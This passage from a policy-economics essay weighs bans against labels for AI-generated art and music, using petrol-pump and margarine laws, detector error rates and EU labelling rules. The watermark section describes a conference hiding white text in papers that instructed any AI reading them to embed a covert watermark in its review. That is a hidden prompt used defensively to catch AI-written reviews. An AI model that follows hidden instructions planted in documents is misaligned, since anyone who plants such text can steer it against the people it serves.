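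The commission also criticised how the money reached performers. Of PPL's £15.1 million income in 1987, record companies received £7.9 million, named performers £2 million and the union £1.3 million. The union's share was meant for unidentified session players, but none of it went to them individually. The commission wanted PPL to pay all performers directly.

The government accepted the main findings (Hansard, 1988), and by the end of the following year PPL had abandoned both restrictions. Hansard (1989) describes a further safeguard: a station that couldn't agree a fee could start playing records and have a tribunal set the fee later. Performers could still earn money from broadcasts, but the union could no longer trade extra hours for jobs.

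### Whether creators could make the same bargain now

A musician who refuses to record withholds only her own labour, whereas a state that forbids records restricts everyone. Petrillo's members gave up their wages, so they had a reason to settle, and the union could end the stoppage as soon as the companies paid. Under a legal ban, buyers bear much of the loss, and only the legislature can lift the ban. Needletime combined the two methods, because the companies had a legal right to refuse permission and the union could threaten them with a strike if they granted too much.

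The price that workers can get for ending a stoppage depends on how well the employer manages without them:

most an employer will pay = profit with the workers − profit without them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record company makes a profit of $100,000 a month when musicians are recording. If they stop, it can still make $80,000 a month while it has unreleased recordings to sell, so it would pay up to $20,000 a month to end the stoppage. Once those recordings run out and its profit falls to $30,000, it would pay up to $70,000. If a song generator lets it make $90,000 a month indefinitely, it will never pay more than $10,000, and a longer stoppage won't help the musicians.

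A trained model is in this respect like a stockpile that never runs out. Refusing to make new work still hurts a developer that needs fresh training data, and Unsplash's photographers cut their uploads, but they couldn't withdraw what was already in the dataset. Illustrators would also find a stoppage much harder to organise than Petrillo did. He controlled nearly every professional player in the country and labour law protected him, while freelancers who agree on prices may break antitrust law.

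People whom a generator can't easily replace have more bargaining power than a session player whose part nobody notices. A film studio needs human work if it wants full copyright in its main characters, and a company may want a famous singer's voice and audience. Decca's rivals settled partly because they feared losing such performers. If listeners strongly prefer human musicians, a company that relies on generated songs could lose customers to one that settles.

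A ban could give musicians some of the bargaining power they lack, but only if they had a say in lifting it. Tidal, for example, could accept AI songs for a fee and keep the money. British record companies shared their licence income with the musicians' union partly because its members could stop recording, whereas the American Federation of Musicians has had to sue for a share of AI licensing income. A legislature could instead ban AI music only from developers that didn't pay into a fund for musicians. Musicians would then be paid without having to strike, but any developer that paid could release as many songs as it liked.

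## Who pays for a protected occupation: margarine and petrol pumps

The American musicians' record fund had a visible price, but the price of a ban has to be estimated. One way to do so is to work out the cost per job protected, which divides what a ban costs buyers and others in a year by the number of jobs that exist only because of the ban:

cost per job protected = (price gap × quantity sold + value of lost choice) ÷ jobs that exist only because of the ban

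There are enough figures on self-service petrol to do this calculation. New Jersey has forbidden drivers to fill their own tanks since 1949, and Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023. The effects of American laws against margarine, a cheap substitute for butter, are harder to quantify, but they show more clearly how unevenly the costs can fall.

### Why the terms are hard to measure

The price gap is the difference between what buyers pay under a ban and what they would pay without it. Comparing a place that has a ban with a neighbour that doesn't can mislead, for example when their taxes differ. Drivers in Oregon, which had a ban, typically paid less for petrol than drivers in neighbouring Washington, which had none, but Washington's fuel tax was 6.5 cents a gallon higher, according to the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis' *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012).

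The quantity sold is easier to find, though it leaves out purchases the higher price prevented. Lost choice has no market price. Drivers who prefer to fill their own tanks lose something even if petrol costs the same, but those who would rather stay in the car may gain if stations would otherwise stop offering service, so the lost-choice term can be negative.

Some stations would employ attendants without a ban. Counting every attendant as a protected job therefore makes the ban look cheaper than it is.

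### How the petrol bans began and ended

econlife (2024) traces New Jersey's ban to a station owner who charged 18.9 cents a gallon when petrol sold for 21.9, because his customers served themselves. Larger stations petitioned for a ban, citing safety and jobs, according to the Knee Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). The law protected them from a competitor whose price was 14 per cent lower, whatever it did for their staff.

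Oregon allowed self-service in rural counties from January 2018 and extended it to the rest of the state in 2023. But according to *Promoting Affordable Fuels*, a guide from the fuel sellers' association WPMA, stations in 16 more populous counties must still provide attendants for at least half their pumps and charge the same price at all of them, so drivers who pump their own fuel there get no discount.

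### Studies of prices and attendants' jobs

In *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (2023), the economist Vitor Melo used the 2018 rural change to estimate the price gap. He compared counties with fewer than 40,000 people, where self-service became legal, with larger counties, where it did not, using daily station prices that customers and others reported to the GasBuddy app from 2016 to 2019. Ending the ban lowered prices by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon, saving a household with three drivers roughly $90 a year.

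If urban stations just across the county line also cut their prices to keep customers, this difference-in-differences estimate is too small. Melo expects a larger effect in New Jersey, where labour costs more. Sal Risalvato, who used to run the state's petrol retailers' association, predicted savings of 15 cents or more.

Oregon's state economists had reached a similar figure with a rougher method. They calculated in 2012 that if Oregon had as many station employees per head as Washington, it would have 7,403 instead of 9,810, or 2,407 fewer. It would also have 104 more stations. They put the cost of the ban at 3 to 5 cents a gallon and called this an upper bound because they attributed every difference between the two states to the ban.

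*Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) uses census records of American petrol stations from 1977 to 1992 to estimate that self-service stations needed about a quarter fewer attendants than full-service ones. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed three attendants instead of four, and customers did the fourth attendant's work in return for a lower price. The price cut therefore overstates what drivers gain, because part of it pays them for pumping their own petrol.

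A ban also doesn't keep employment constant. From May 2020 to May 2023, the number of service attendants fell from 10,180 to 8,910 in New Jersey and from 6,990 to 5,950 in Oregon, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In May 2024, after Oregon's repeal, the state had 6,080, according to Wagedex's *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants in Oregon*, which republishes the bureau's data. That rise is weak evidence that repeal eliminated no jobs. The bureau pools about three years of surveys, so a sudden loss would show up slowly, and many Oregon stations still had to provide attendants.

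### What a job costs in New Jersey

In 2023 drivers in New Jersey used about 3.49 billion gallons of petrol on the roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor-Fuel Use* (2024). At 4.4 cents a gallon, the ban cost them:

$0.044 × 3,489,648,000 = about $153.5 million

The number of protected jobs comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Attendants were 3.48 times as common among New Jersey's workers as among American workers generally. At the national rate the state would have had 8,910 ÷ 3.48, or about 2,560, so the ban accounts for about 6,350 jobs. Leaving aside lost choice, the cost per job is:

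$153.5 million ÷ 6,350 = about $24,200 a year

The count of attendants includes people at repair shops and car dealers, so the calculation assumes that those jobs are as common in New Jersey as elsewhere. The staffing estimate from Basker and colleagues, one extra attendant for every 700,000 gallons, instead gives about 5,000 jobs across the state.

The price gap matters more than the choice between these two job counts:

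| Price gap per gallon | Cost to drivers a year | Cost per job if the ban protects 6,350 | Cost per job if it protects 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $105 million | $16,000 | $21,000 |
| 4.4 cents | $154 million | $24,000 | $31,000 |
| 15 cents | $523 million | $82,000 | $105,000 |

New Jersey's attendants earned $33,360 a year on average, so the lower figures seem implausible. Paying 6,350 attendants that wage would cost about 6.1 cents per gallon. Either New Jersey's price gap is larger than rural Oregon's, as Melo expects, or the ban protects fewer jobs, or station owners pay part of the wages themselves.

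Most of what drivers pay goes to attendants as wages, but an attendant gains only the difference between this job and her next best option. If she could earn $30,000 elsewhere, the ban raises her income by $3,360, while drivers pay perhaps ten times that. Owners told Oregon's lawmakers in 2023 that they couldn't find enough attendants. One said he still had vacancies despite offering top pay, insurance and retirement benefits, according to Fortune (2023). Where workers are that scarce, most attendants could probably find other jobs. The same ban would be much better value where displaced workers had few alternatives, as Britain's hand spinners did.

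### What drivers get for their money

New Jersey's drivers also get a service, since they can stay in the car while someone else fills the tank. Basker and colleagues assume 10.5 gallons a visit, based on surveys from the early 1980s, so a price gap of 4.4 cents a gallon adds 46 cents to each fill-up. Drivers who would willingly pay that much for the service lose nothing from the ban.

Many people seem to like the service. At one station in Bend, Oregon, only 15 to 20 per cent of customers served themselves a month after self-service became legal, according to its owner in KTVZ's *‘We’re here to help’*. The price was the same either way, and some customers may not have learned how to pump their own petrol. In one New Jersey poll, 60 per cent of people backed the ban under one of the alternatives the pollsters put to them, and Governor Phil Murphy said in 2019 that trying to reverse it would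 be "political suicide". The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don’t pump their own gas* reports both the poll and Murphy's remark.

Where self-service was legal, some drivers who would have paid the true cost of full service may never have had that option. Full-service stations had nearly disappeared from those places by 1992. In eastern Massachusetts in 1987, stations charged seven to nine cents a gallon more for service, while estimates from Basker and colleagues imply that the extra labour cost about two cents. This is a good argument for the ban, though it depends on how many drivers would have paid the true cost.

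The ban in effect makes everyone else subsidize people who want service, as UO Matters' *Oregon’s self-service ban raises gas prices just $0.04* (2022) points out. It can also keep businesses away. Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blames New Jersey's ban for the absence of Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of very large travel stops. A price comparison doesn't capture what the state's drivers would have bought there.

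### Safety and disabled drivers

Defenders of the bans also say that attendants prevent accidents. American petrol stations have more than 4,000 fires a year, which together cause an average of three deaths, 43 injuries and $30 million of damage, according to OPB's *Self-serve gas will be legal in Oregon when governor signs bill* (2023). Nearly half of the fires don't involve vehicles, and the figures for fires at the pump don't separate mechanical faults from drivers' mistakes.

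The safety benefit can't justify the cost, even on a generous reading of these figures. New Jersey uses 2.65 per cent of the country's road petrol, so its proportional share of the harm would be one death every 12 or 13 years, plus about one injury and $800,000 of damage a year. If the ban prevented all of that, drivers would still pay more than $150 million a year for it. Attendants face risks too. Oregon's fire marshal suspended the ban during recent heatwaves, and one owner told lawmakers that his staff couldn't stay outside for long in wildfire smoke.

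The case for attendants is stronger for disabled and elderly drivers, because some of them can't fill a tank at all. Federal and Oregon law requires staffed stations to help disabled drivers, but this doesn't help them when nobody is on duty. Dodds, of the motoring club AAA, supported Oregon's equal-price rule because it keeps people who need an attendant from paying more. In East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023), she also says that the old ban had no significant effect on prices, which is consistent with Melo's estimate if about a cent per dollar counts as insignificant.

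A rule that every station must keep some attended pumps meets this need at a lower cost than a complete ban, but it may not satisfy the attendants. Their union, UFCW Local 555, proposed a ballot measure in October 2023 to restore the ban, and its political director said self-service had put people out of work and made stations less accessible and more dangerous (OPB, 2023). Convenience Store News reported that other opponents of repeal worried about older and disabled workers because they have fewer jobs to choose from. For an attendant in that position, keeping the job could be worth close to the whole wage.

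### Margarine and the colour yellow

Margarine reached the United States in the 1870s, and within a decade 37 American companies were making it, according to National Geographic. Dairy farmers wanted it off the market. New York banned it in 1884, but the state's highest court struck the law down as a disguised attempt to protect the dairy industry from fair competition, as Sentient Media reports. LIFE's *The Politics of Butter vs. Margarine* lists six other states that banned it outright, including Wisconsin and Minnesota.

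Congress taxed margarine instead, at two cents a pound from 1886. Supporters of the laws said that dishonest traders were selling margarine as butter. FEE's *The War on Margarine* (2002) reports this argument but regards it as a pretext. Fraud was a reasonable concern, and the 1886 Act addressed it with rules on labels and packaging. But in 1902 Congress raised the tax on margarine colored yellow to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on white margarine to a quarter of a cent. The higher tax applied even when buyers knew that the yellow product was margarine.

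Thirty-two states went further and forbade makers to dye margarine yellow. Vermont, New Hampshire and South Dakota required them to dye it pink, until the Supreme Court ruled against the requirement. In 1904 the court upheld the federal tax and declined to examine Congress's motives.

These rules worked as a partial ban. Margarine is naturally white, but buyers preferred it yellow, like butter. The law left white margarine on sale and made yellow margarine expensive or illegal. Makers responded by selling white margarine with yellow colouring for customers to mix in at home. Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink* shows a 1948 advertisement for Delrich, a brand that came with a capsule of dye called a "color berry".

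Home colouring limited how much the rule could help butter. Where yellow margarine was legal but heavily taxed, a buyer could choose the least costly of three options:

extra cost per pound = the smallest of (extra tax on yellow margarine, trouble of colouring it at home, dislike of eating it white)

Suppose the extra tax on coloured margarine is 10 cents, and a buyer would pay 6 cents to avoid eating it white. Mixing in loose dye is 8 cents' worth of trouble, so she eats the margarine white, and the rule makes it 6 cents less attractive compared with butter. If a dye capsule reduces the trouble to 3 cents, she colours the margarine herself, and butter's protection falls by half, to 3 cents.

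The time people spent kneading dye into margarine in their kitchens didn't pay anyone's wages. A driver's extra 4.4 cents a gallon at least helps to employ an attendant, but dairy farmers gained from the kneading only when the nuisance persuaded someone to buy butter.

### Why the dairy coalition broke

Margarine laws lasted for decades although far more people ate spreads than made butter. *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) uses the interest-group theory of government to investigate why the rules were so severe in the United States and even more severe in Canada. According to that theory, people organise when each has a lot at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law gives 100,000 dairy farmers $100 a year each and costs 30 million buyers 50 cents each. Buyers lose $15 million and farmers gain only $10 million, but a farmer has much more reason to lobby over $100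 than a buyer has over 50 cents.

According to Classic City News, Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1948, except for a brief period around the First World War, and Quebec prohibited yellow margarine until 2008.

In the United States, the coalition broke up when other farmers gained a financial interest in margarine. Its makers had started with animal fat but came to use more vegetable oil, much of it from soybeans. Historians at the U.S. House of Representatives explain that Midwestern members of Congress then represented soybean growers as well as dairy farmers and no longer opposed margarine as a bloc. Witnesses at a 1948 Senate Finance Committee hearing included the American Soybean Association, wholesale grocers and the League of Women Voters, along with Wisconsin's farm cooperatives.

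Butter had also become much more expensive in the 1940s, which gave ordinary buyers a stronger reason to care about the margarine tax. Farmers' support for repealing it rose from 39 per cent in 1948 to 54 per cent in January 1949, according to Gallup's *Americans Favored Margarine Tax Repeal*. More than three-quarters of Americans wanted repeal that year.

The dairy industry tried to keep yellow margarine illegal by giving up the federal tax on margarine. A national federation of milk producers commissioned a 1949 cartoon calling for this, which is reproduced in MNopedia's *A New Policy on Butter and Oleomargarine*. Congress didn't accept the proposal, and President Truman signed the repeal in March 1950, as American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2026) recounts, though the last state bans on yellow margarine lasted into the 1960s.

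### How the costs fall

New Jersey's ban has lasted partly because it costs each driver little. On Melo's figures, someone who buys 656 gallons a year, the American average in 2015, pays about $29 extra. Petrol in the state averaged $3.71 a gallon on 30 November 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *New Jersey gas prices drop 9 cents in a week to $3.71* (2026), so the extra 4.4 cents a gallon is little more than 1 per cent of the price and about half of that week's nine-cent fall.

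Makers of a banned substitute can lose their whole business. When Ohio or Wisconsin banned margarine, a local manufacturer had to move, change products or close, while its customers could switch to butter. A musician who sells only AI-generated songs is in a similar position when a streaming service removes those songs.

Poorer buyers usually lose more when the banned product is the cheap one. Suppose two families each eat 50 pounds of spread a year. The richer family buys butter anyway, so a ten-cent tax per pound of yellow margarine costs it nothing. The poorer family pays up to $5 more, or buys white margarine and either colours it at home or eats it white. With petrol, rich and poor drivers pay the same extra amount per gallon, though $29 matters more to someone on a low income.

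A ban on AI pictures would probably resemble the margarine laws more than the petrol pump rules. In the invented illustration market described earlier, buyers gained $28,000 a month from AI, including $10,000 from 5,000 extra pictures. A ban would take away that gain and return 300 six-hour commissions a month to illustrators, or about 11 full-time jobs. Buyers would lose about $30,000 a year for each job restored, compared with full-time pay of about $38,000 at $20 an hour. More than a third of that cost would fall on people who would not pay $120 for a picture and so would go without.

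That share would grow as more people used the tools. If they made 50,000 of these pictures a month instead of 5,000, the ban would protect the same 11 jobs at a cost of about $126,000 per job.

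## Detecting AI output and enforcing a ban today

Most people can't tell by listening whether a song came from an AI generator. When the polling firm Ipsos gave 9,000 people a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, 97 per cent could not tell the difference, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Anyone enforcing a ban therefore needs other evidence, which can come from detection software, marks that a generator puts in its output, records stored in a file, drafts and other proof of how someone worked, or the maker's own declaration.

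### Statistical detectors

A detector learns from examples of human and AI work and then gives each new work a score. Its operator flags everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI work but also flags more human work by mistake, and these mistakes are called false positives.

The best text detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages by well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that leading AI models wrote from a short prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

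Free tools can be far worse. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text. They recommend that an institution set the highest false positive rate it will accept, then look for a tool that meets it. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. Pangram is weaker outside English, where its newest version caught 71 per cent of AI text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

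Detection is least reliable on new AI models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's earlier models, set them to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human abstracts, and tested them on the same company's later models. The detectors caught at least 85 per cent of the rewrites from 18 of the 20 later models, but only 27 per cent of those from GPT-5 and 4 per cent of those from Muse-Glimmer, a downloadable model from Meta.

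An institution could run a separate detector for every model and flag a text if any of them objects. The false positives then add up. If *n* detectors each wrongly flag a share α of human work, and their errors are independent, the combined rate is:

1 − (1 − α)^n

If 23 detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of human abstracts, and their mistakes are independent, about 21 per cent of human abstracts will be flagged by at least one detector. Nakajima and Mizuno measured 12 per cent, because the detectors often made the same mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged less than 1 per cent of human abstracts but missed a third of those written by Muse-Glimmer. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract in 5,000 but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's.

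Music detectors have the same weakness. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) tested detectors on 12 music generators, introduced one at a time. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, a leading detector caught at most 27 per cent of a new generator's tracks before it was updated. The paper's own detector caught 57 per cent, and 93 per cent after being trained on 25 of the new generator's tracks. Even with this improvement, a 5 per cent false positive rate would be too high for a streaming service.

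### A day's uploads at Deezer

In April 2026 Deezer received about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44 per cent of its uploads. The number of other tracks was therefore:

75,000 ÷ 0.44 − 75,000 = about 95,000

The table shows how many of those a detector would wrongly flag.

| False positive rate | Tracks wrongly flagged a day | Tracks wrongly flagged a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750 | 1.7 million |
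| 1% | 950 | 347,000 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 35,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3,500 |

Deezer says its detector wrongly flags less than 0.01 per cent of human-made tracks, which would be fewer than ten a day. It also says the detector misses about two in every thousand AI tracks, or 150 a day. If those rates hold as new generators appear, detection is good enough for a large service to enforce a ban on wholly AI-generated songs.

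The same detector can be much less reliable where AI work is rare. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, only about one in 80 of the tracks flagged at Deezer would be human-made, because so many uploads are AI-generated. If a small shop received 10,000 tracks, of which 100 were AI-generated, a detector with the same error rate would flag 99 human-made tracks along with the AI ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

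### Marks and file records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise the output later. Human work is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance, so false positives are rare. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML used a version of this in 2026 to find reviewers who had let AI write their reviews. The organisers hid white text in each paper that told any AI system reading it to put a covert watermark in its review.

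Suppose an honest review has a one-in-a-million chance of containing its watermark by accident. Across 75,000 honest reviews, roughly as many reviews as another big conference received in 2025, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 7 per cent. A detector with a 3 per cent false positive rate would wrongly flag 2,250 of those reviews.

A watermark helps only if somebody adds it and it survives editing. A developer can watermark every song its service produces, and some laws now require developers to mark their output. But a person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the mark out, so a missing watermark is weak evidence that a work was made without AI.

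File records can help people show that they made something themselves. Content Credentials, an industry system that Gao and colleagues mention, store machine-readable information about a file's origin. A camera can record that it took a photograph, and an editing program can add what it changed. A digital signature lets software detect later tampering with the record. But older pictures have no such record, and many websites remove it from uploaded files. Treating every picture without a record as AI-made would exclude a lot of human work.

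### Who gets wrongly flagged

AI detectors wrongly flag electronic music most often, according to Boisvert's *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (2026), because they react to drum machines, synthetic sounds and altered vocals. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) found that ordinary editing can leave traces similar to those of AI. A detector with a low average false positive rate may therefore still flag a few producers' songs repeatedly.

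Most independent musicians reach streaming services through distributors such as TuneCore and DistroKid, which can reject a track before its release. In 2026 TuneCore rejected a song by Papa Michigan, a veteran Jamaican dancehall singer, saying it had found signs of unlicensed AI tools. Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026) reports that he appealed and asked for a human reviewer. He also posted a video showing the studio and the musicians who had played on the track. He eventually took the song off the album and released the rest.

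The metal band Zao had used TuneCore for more than a decade when it received a similar accusation. The band could not get a person to explain the decision, and Vice reports that TuneCore relented after the band complained publicly. A beginner with few followers could not have applied the same pressure.

Distributors have a strong reason to be too strict, because letting an AI song through can expose them to a lawsuit, while wrongly rejecting an unknown musician costs them very little. Universal sued DistroKid in September 2026, accusing it of distributing infringing recordings and low-quality AI music, which DistroKid denies. *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) describes an aggressive purge that followed, including complaints from some artists who said they had done nothing wrong.

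*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) recommends using detector scores only to support a human decision. That would be expensive at Deezer's scale. If reviewers spent 15 minutes on each of the 75,000 tracks flagged in a day, they would need 18,750 hours, or a day's work for more than 2,300 people. A company is likely to review a track only when someone appeals, which leaves musicians to prove that their work isn't AI-generated.

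### Proof of process and declarations

In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music, another distributor, asks musicians for project files from recording software, early demos or separate instrument tracks, and footage of the music being made. It also asks for signs of a real career, such as live performances, press coverage and social media accounts with a long history. Ditto promises to review the evidence within seven days.

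This procedure is reasonable for an established band, but someone releasing a first song has no press coverage, and a musician reissuing an old recording may have lost the project files. The evidence is also getting easier to produce with AI, since music generators can now supply a song's separate layers. Dated project files that show a song changing over several weeks are more convincing than a finished set of tracks.

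Asking people to declare their use of AI costs much less than checking it. Spotify lets musicians say how they used AI in a song, and since August 2026 it has also let them say whether the artist's public persona is AI-made. Spotify also checks profiles for AI personas itself and lets people appeal against the label, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Without checks, many people don't disclose their use of AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that newspapers rarely disclosed it when they could decide for themselves whether to do so.

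A penalty discourages sellers from hiding AI use if they might get caught. If a seller gains $50 by hiding it and would lose an account worth $500 if discovered, lying is profitable on average when the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. A photographer with ten years of sales on a site has an account worth protecting, but someone who opens a new account for every batch of songs has almost nothing to lose. Requiring declarations therefore works best on the sellers who are least likely to flood a market.

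### Songs, drafts and photographs with some AI in them

A detector that gives one verdict for a whole work is badly suited to works that mix human and AI output, such as a song that people wrote and played but an AI voice sings. In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) simulated such songs by passing either the voice or the backing of 150 human recordings through software that leaves the same traces as a generator. They then ran the results through a detector that had been almost perfect on wholly human and wholly AI tracks.

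The detector classed 55 per cent of the songs with an AI voice as fully AI-generated when voice and backing were at their original balance. Turning the voice up raised that to 89 per cent, and turning it down lowered it to 12 per cent. The detector also classed 99 per cent of the songs with a human voice over AI backing as fully AI-generated, probably because drums and other instruments dominate the high frequencies it examines. Tidal's rule allows both kinds of song, but a platform that relied on this detector to enforce it would remove most of them. Rigaud and colleagues built separate detectors for the voice and the backing, which did better but still had trouble recognising a real singer over AI instruments.

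Even perfect detection wouldn't settle whether to ban a song that people wrote and played but that has an AI lead vocal. ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026) explains that the industry's labelling standard counts such a song as AI-generated because of the lead vocal. Banning it might preserve work for a singer, but the songwriter and band would lose income.

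A detector can analyse only the final wording, which makes it hard to identify an AI draft that a person has rewritten. A novelist could take her plot and characters from an AI draft, rewrite every sentence and leave few traces. A writer who thought of everything herself can get into trouble for asking AI to tidy her prose. Saha and colleagues had AI models polish the grammar and flow of human-written reviews without changing their content, and Pangram and GPTZero each classed about 3 per cent of the results as AI. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026) found that partly edited texts were often harder to classify than either human originals or heavily AI-edited versions.

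Some detectors can label a text "mixed," and a platform has to decide how to treat that label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" as AI and accepted lower-confidence verdicts. A ban on any AI help, like Stack Overflow's, therefore puts more human writers at risk of being wrongly flagged than a ban on wholly generated text. Saved drafts could show how much a writer changed, but the platform would still have to decide how much rewriting is enough.

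Photographs are hard to classify because retouching is so common. If a wedding photographer uses AI to remove a lamp post from behind the couple, the picture counts as AI-generated under TikTok's definition, which includes any image modified by machine learning, but not under Pixiv's, which requires AI to have done all or most of the work. Pixiv's approach makes more sense if the aim is to protect photographers, since the couple still hired one, but it may not protect retouchers who used to make such edits by hand. A file record would be more useful here than a detector because it can show both the original photograph and the later edit. The rule could then treat removing a lamp post differently from replacing a person.

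### What a platform never sees

Platforms can enforce a ban only on work that people submit to them, and cutting off access to the tools instead is not realistic. The best downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones, so if a country made commercial services refuse to write songs, many users would switch to software on their own computers. A developer can't take a model back once people have copied it, as the leak of NovelAI's image generator showed.

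A national ban is also hard to enforce against producers abroad. A law against making AI songs wouldn't bind someone in another country who uploads them through a distributor. A law against selling them could still apply when the songs reach a domestic platform, much as the emperor's ban on ribbons depended on the Frankfurt fair. Enforcement would be harder than at the fair, though, because the platform would have to recognise AI songs from the files alone.

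Private use escapes both kinds of law. A company that once paid an illustrator for pictures in its training manuals can generate them in-house and never upload them anywhere. In the invented illustration market, clients stopped ordering 300 commissions a month. If they replaced 180 of those with pictures they generate privately, a ban on every platform could bring back at most 120. Nobody knows the real proportion, but it is probably highest for routine work that never leaves the firm.

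### Charts and shops compared with individuals

A ban is easiest to enforce where there are few works to check and each one matters. A music chart with 20 new entries a week would need one full-time employee to spend two hours checking each. It can ask for project files and interview the producer, and an artist who wants a number-one award has a reason to cooperate. Hits also attract outside scrutiny. Early in 2026, a folk-pop song by an unknown artist called Jacub became Sweden's biggest hit of the year so far, with more than five million streams in a few weeks, and journalists then began investigating who Jacub was (TechRepublic, *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music*, 2026).

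Gatekeepers of this kind can also combine several kinds of evidence. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS rejected 178 papers, or 18 per cent of the submissions to one of its tracks, mainly because Pangram had flagged a large share of the passages in each. The organisers also considered authors' declarations and patterns in their submissions. If a detector wrongly flags 3 per cent of AI-polished passages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least half of the passages in a paper with ten of them is about 1 in 185,000. Saha and colleagues warn that errors may not be independent, because one author's style could trigger the same mistake throughout a paper.

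A shop like Bandcamp has a harder task than a chart, because it must judge obscure music as well as hits. Bandcamp encourages users to report suspected AI music. Side-Line's *After Bandcamp's 'No AI' ban, the first artists report deleted catalogs* describes musicians who say they lost whole catalogues after such reports, and others who fear malicious reports. Their accounts don't show how many removals were wrong, but a shop can reduce the harm from mistakes by hearing an appeal before it deletes anything.

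Enforcing a ban on individuals would be much more intrusive, because a government would have to inspect people's computers to stop them generating songs at home. Punishing listeners would be unfair, because they often don't know that a song is AI-generated. In a survey for Deezer, 74 per cent of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no wholly AI-generated music. Yet of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one such track (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

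Streaming services can also fight fraud without deciding how a song was made. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it doesn't pay royalties on fraudulent streams. If AI tracks are 2 per cent of all streams and 85 per cent of those are fraudulent, only 0.3 per cent of all streams are genuine plays of AI music. Banning the tracks would then add about $3 to the income of a musician who earns $1,000 a year from the service. But fraud checks don't help a composer of background music whose real listeners have switched to AI.

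## Whether labels protect human makers as well as a ban would

A label leaves AI work on sale and relies on buyers to turn it down. It returns work to people only if buyers notice the label, believe it and prefer human work enough to pay any extra cost:

share of AI sales that return to people = share of buyers who notice the label × share of those who believe it × share of those who then choose human work

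As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of buyers notice a label, 80 per cent of those believe it, and 25 per cent of those who believe it choose human work instead. The label would then move only 12 per cent of AI sales back to human makers.

The label also has to reach someone who doesn't already know the work is AI-generated. A publisher that generates a book cover already knows, so a label helps illustrators only if readers see it and the publisher fears losing those readers.

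### Labelling laws in Europe, China and New York

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the systems' output so that software can recognise it. People who use the systems professionally must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

*EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Providers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice have until February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with one another's. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

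The law's main purpose is to prevent deception, so it covers only some creative work. The table lists examples from guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July.

| AI-made work | Visible disclosure |
|---|---|
| Advertising image that misleads people about a product | Full label |
| Self-published book on climate change that nobody reviewed | Full label |
| Music in the style of an existing artist | Lighter disclosure |
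| Film with a digital replica of a dead actor | Lighter disclosure |
| Newspaper article that an editor has properly checked | None |
| Real actors in front of a generated landscape | None |
| Voice of a fictional character in an audiobook, if nobody is misled about the narrator | None |
| Fantasy novel | None |

The lighter disclosure rule applies to work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The work's maker must still disclose that it contains a deepfake, but in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

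These exceptions are reasonable in a law against deception, since few people mistake a picture of a dragon for a photograph. But they leave fantasy illustrators and many audiobook narrators unprotected. The exception for edited text gives newspapers a reason to keep editors, who must check facts as well as spelling, but no reason to keep writers. Translators may likewise end up reviewing AI translations, which need no label after human review.

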